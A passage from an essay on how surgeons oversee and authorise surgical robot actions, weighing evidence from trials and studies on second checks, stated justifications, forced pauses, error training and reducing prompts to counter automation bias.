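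Combining people and machines looks more promising. In one experiment with screw placement in the spine, the surgeon and robot shared control of the drill, while the system gave the surgeon force feedback and tracked where the surgeon was looking. This combination did better than either the surgeon or the robot alone. Another system adjusted how much of the work STAR did based on its confidence, and took less of the operator's time than manual control.

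Perhaps the most useful proposal is that the robot should automatically change how it moves when the registration is uncertain. If the alignment gets worse, the robot could slow down or widen its margins without waiting for anyone to notice. The surgeon would still have to decide whether to register again, but missing a warning would be less harmful.

Cho and colleagues also warn that laboratory results may not hold in the operating room, because people behave differently when they believe the stakes are real. This warning applies equally to the gallbladder experiment and to their own proposals.

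### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

None of the remedies for poor authorisation has strong evidence from robotic surgery, so the comparison has to rely on other kinds of work.

A check by a second person is among the best-supported ways to catch errors. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial on the Effect of a Double Check on the Detection of Medication Errors*, Douglass, Elder and colleagues (2018) planted two errors in a simulated emergency. Nurses working alone caught a wrong vial 54% of the time, and pairs caught it every time. Only 9% of nurses working alone caught a dose based on the wrong weight. Pairs did better, at 33%, but two thirds of them still missed it.

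The benefit of a second reviewer depends on that person judging independently. In the illustration with 1,000 requests, requiring two independent reviewers to agree would cut unsafe approvals from 30 to about 18 but raise wrong refusals from 219 to about 388. A second reviewer who simply copied the first would improve nothing, and an assistant who hears "two millimetres deeper, all right?" from a senior surgeon may well do that. It would be better to ask the assistant what the landmark check shows before the surgeon gives an opinion.

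Asking for a stated reason has also worked in a randomised trial, though in a very different setting. Meeker, Linder and colleagues (2016), in *Effect of Behavioral Interventions on Inappropriate Antibiotic Prescribing*, asked some doctors to type a justification that would appear in the patient's record. Inappropriate prescriptions fell from 23.2% to 5.2% in this group, and from 24.1% to 13.1% among doctors who received no such prompt. Doctors may have prescribed more carefully because colleagues could read the justification, so a menu that lets a surgeon tap "clinical need" would probably do much less. The reason also has to come from the surgeon, because a fluent explanation from the robot may persuade the surgeon to accept a bad movement.

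A forced pause can make people think, but they dislike it. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) had 199 people judge meals with the help of an AI system. Some had to make their own decision before seeing the system's advice, or wait for the advice to appear. These designs reduced reliance on wrong advice more than explanations did, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that worked best. Surgeons might look for a way round the pause. A ten-second pause is also dangerous while an artery is bleeding, though it is reasonable before someone clips a duct.

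There is less evidence on training with planted errors. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of automated decision aids*, trained 24 people to run a simulated process plant with an automated assistant. Those who saw the assistant fail during training later checked its advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. Surgeons could practise this way on a simulator, where a wrong boundary would not injure a patient. How long the effect lasts is important, because a surgeon might not meet a real fault until years after the training.

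The main evidence for fewer prompts is the override figures. If 92% of overrides of one type of warning are appropriate, most of those warnings probably only get people used to clicking through them. But removing prompts is also risky. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI system that withheld its advice when it was unsure. This reduced the harm from wrong advice but increased false negatives, in which a clinician misses a real problem. A surgeon might similarly take the absence of a prompt to mean that an area is safe. Designers should therefore remove prompts about harmless movements first, and make it clear when the robot has not checked something.

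A hospital could reasonably start by requiring an independent second check and a spoken reason for exceptions that can cause permanent harm. Both have worked in randomised experiments and take only seconds, but neither would help much if the robot required them at every step.

### What a reviewer sees that the boundary leaves out

One objection to these results is that human review is meant to catch problems that nobody put into the boundary. A forbidden region does not account for an unexpected tumour, a loose clip or a second layer of bowel that has slipped out of the jaw. Similarly, Cho and colleagues write that experienced surgeons recognise and compensate for slight registration misalignments, while current robots typically carry out the plan without independently checking the alignment.

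The reply is convincing for errors that look wrong to someone who examines the tissue, but weaker for errors that look right, such as a main bile duct that resembles the duct the surgeon means to cut. It supports review in which the surgeon adds information the robot did not have, for example by touching a bone landmark with a probe or pulling gently on a duct to see where it leads. Looking at a coloured boundary on a screen and pressing "confirm" mostly checks the robot's picture against itself.

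The experiments can't show how often reviewers catch such unmodelled problems, because researchers usually plant errors they have already thought of. Hospitals could find out more from their own records. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI's result and the final decision, and examining the changes for the worse as well as the useful corrections. Independent surgeons could do the same with a robot's recordings, provided they also look at requests that the reviewer approved without any apparent problem.
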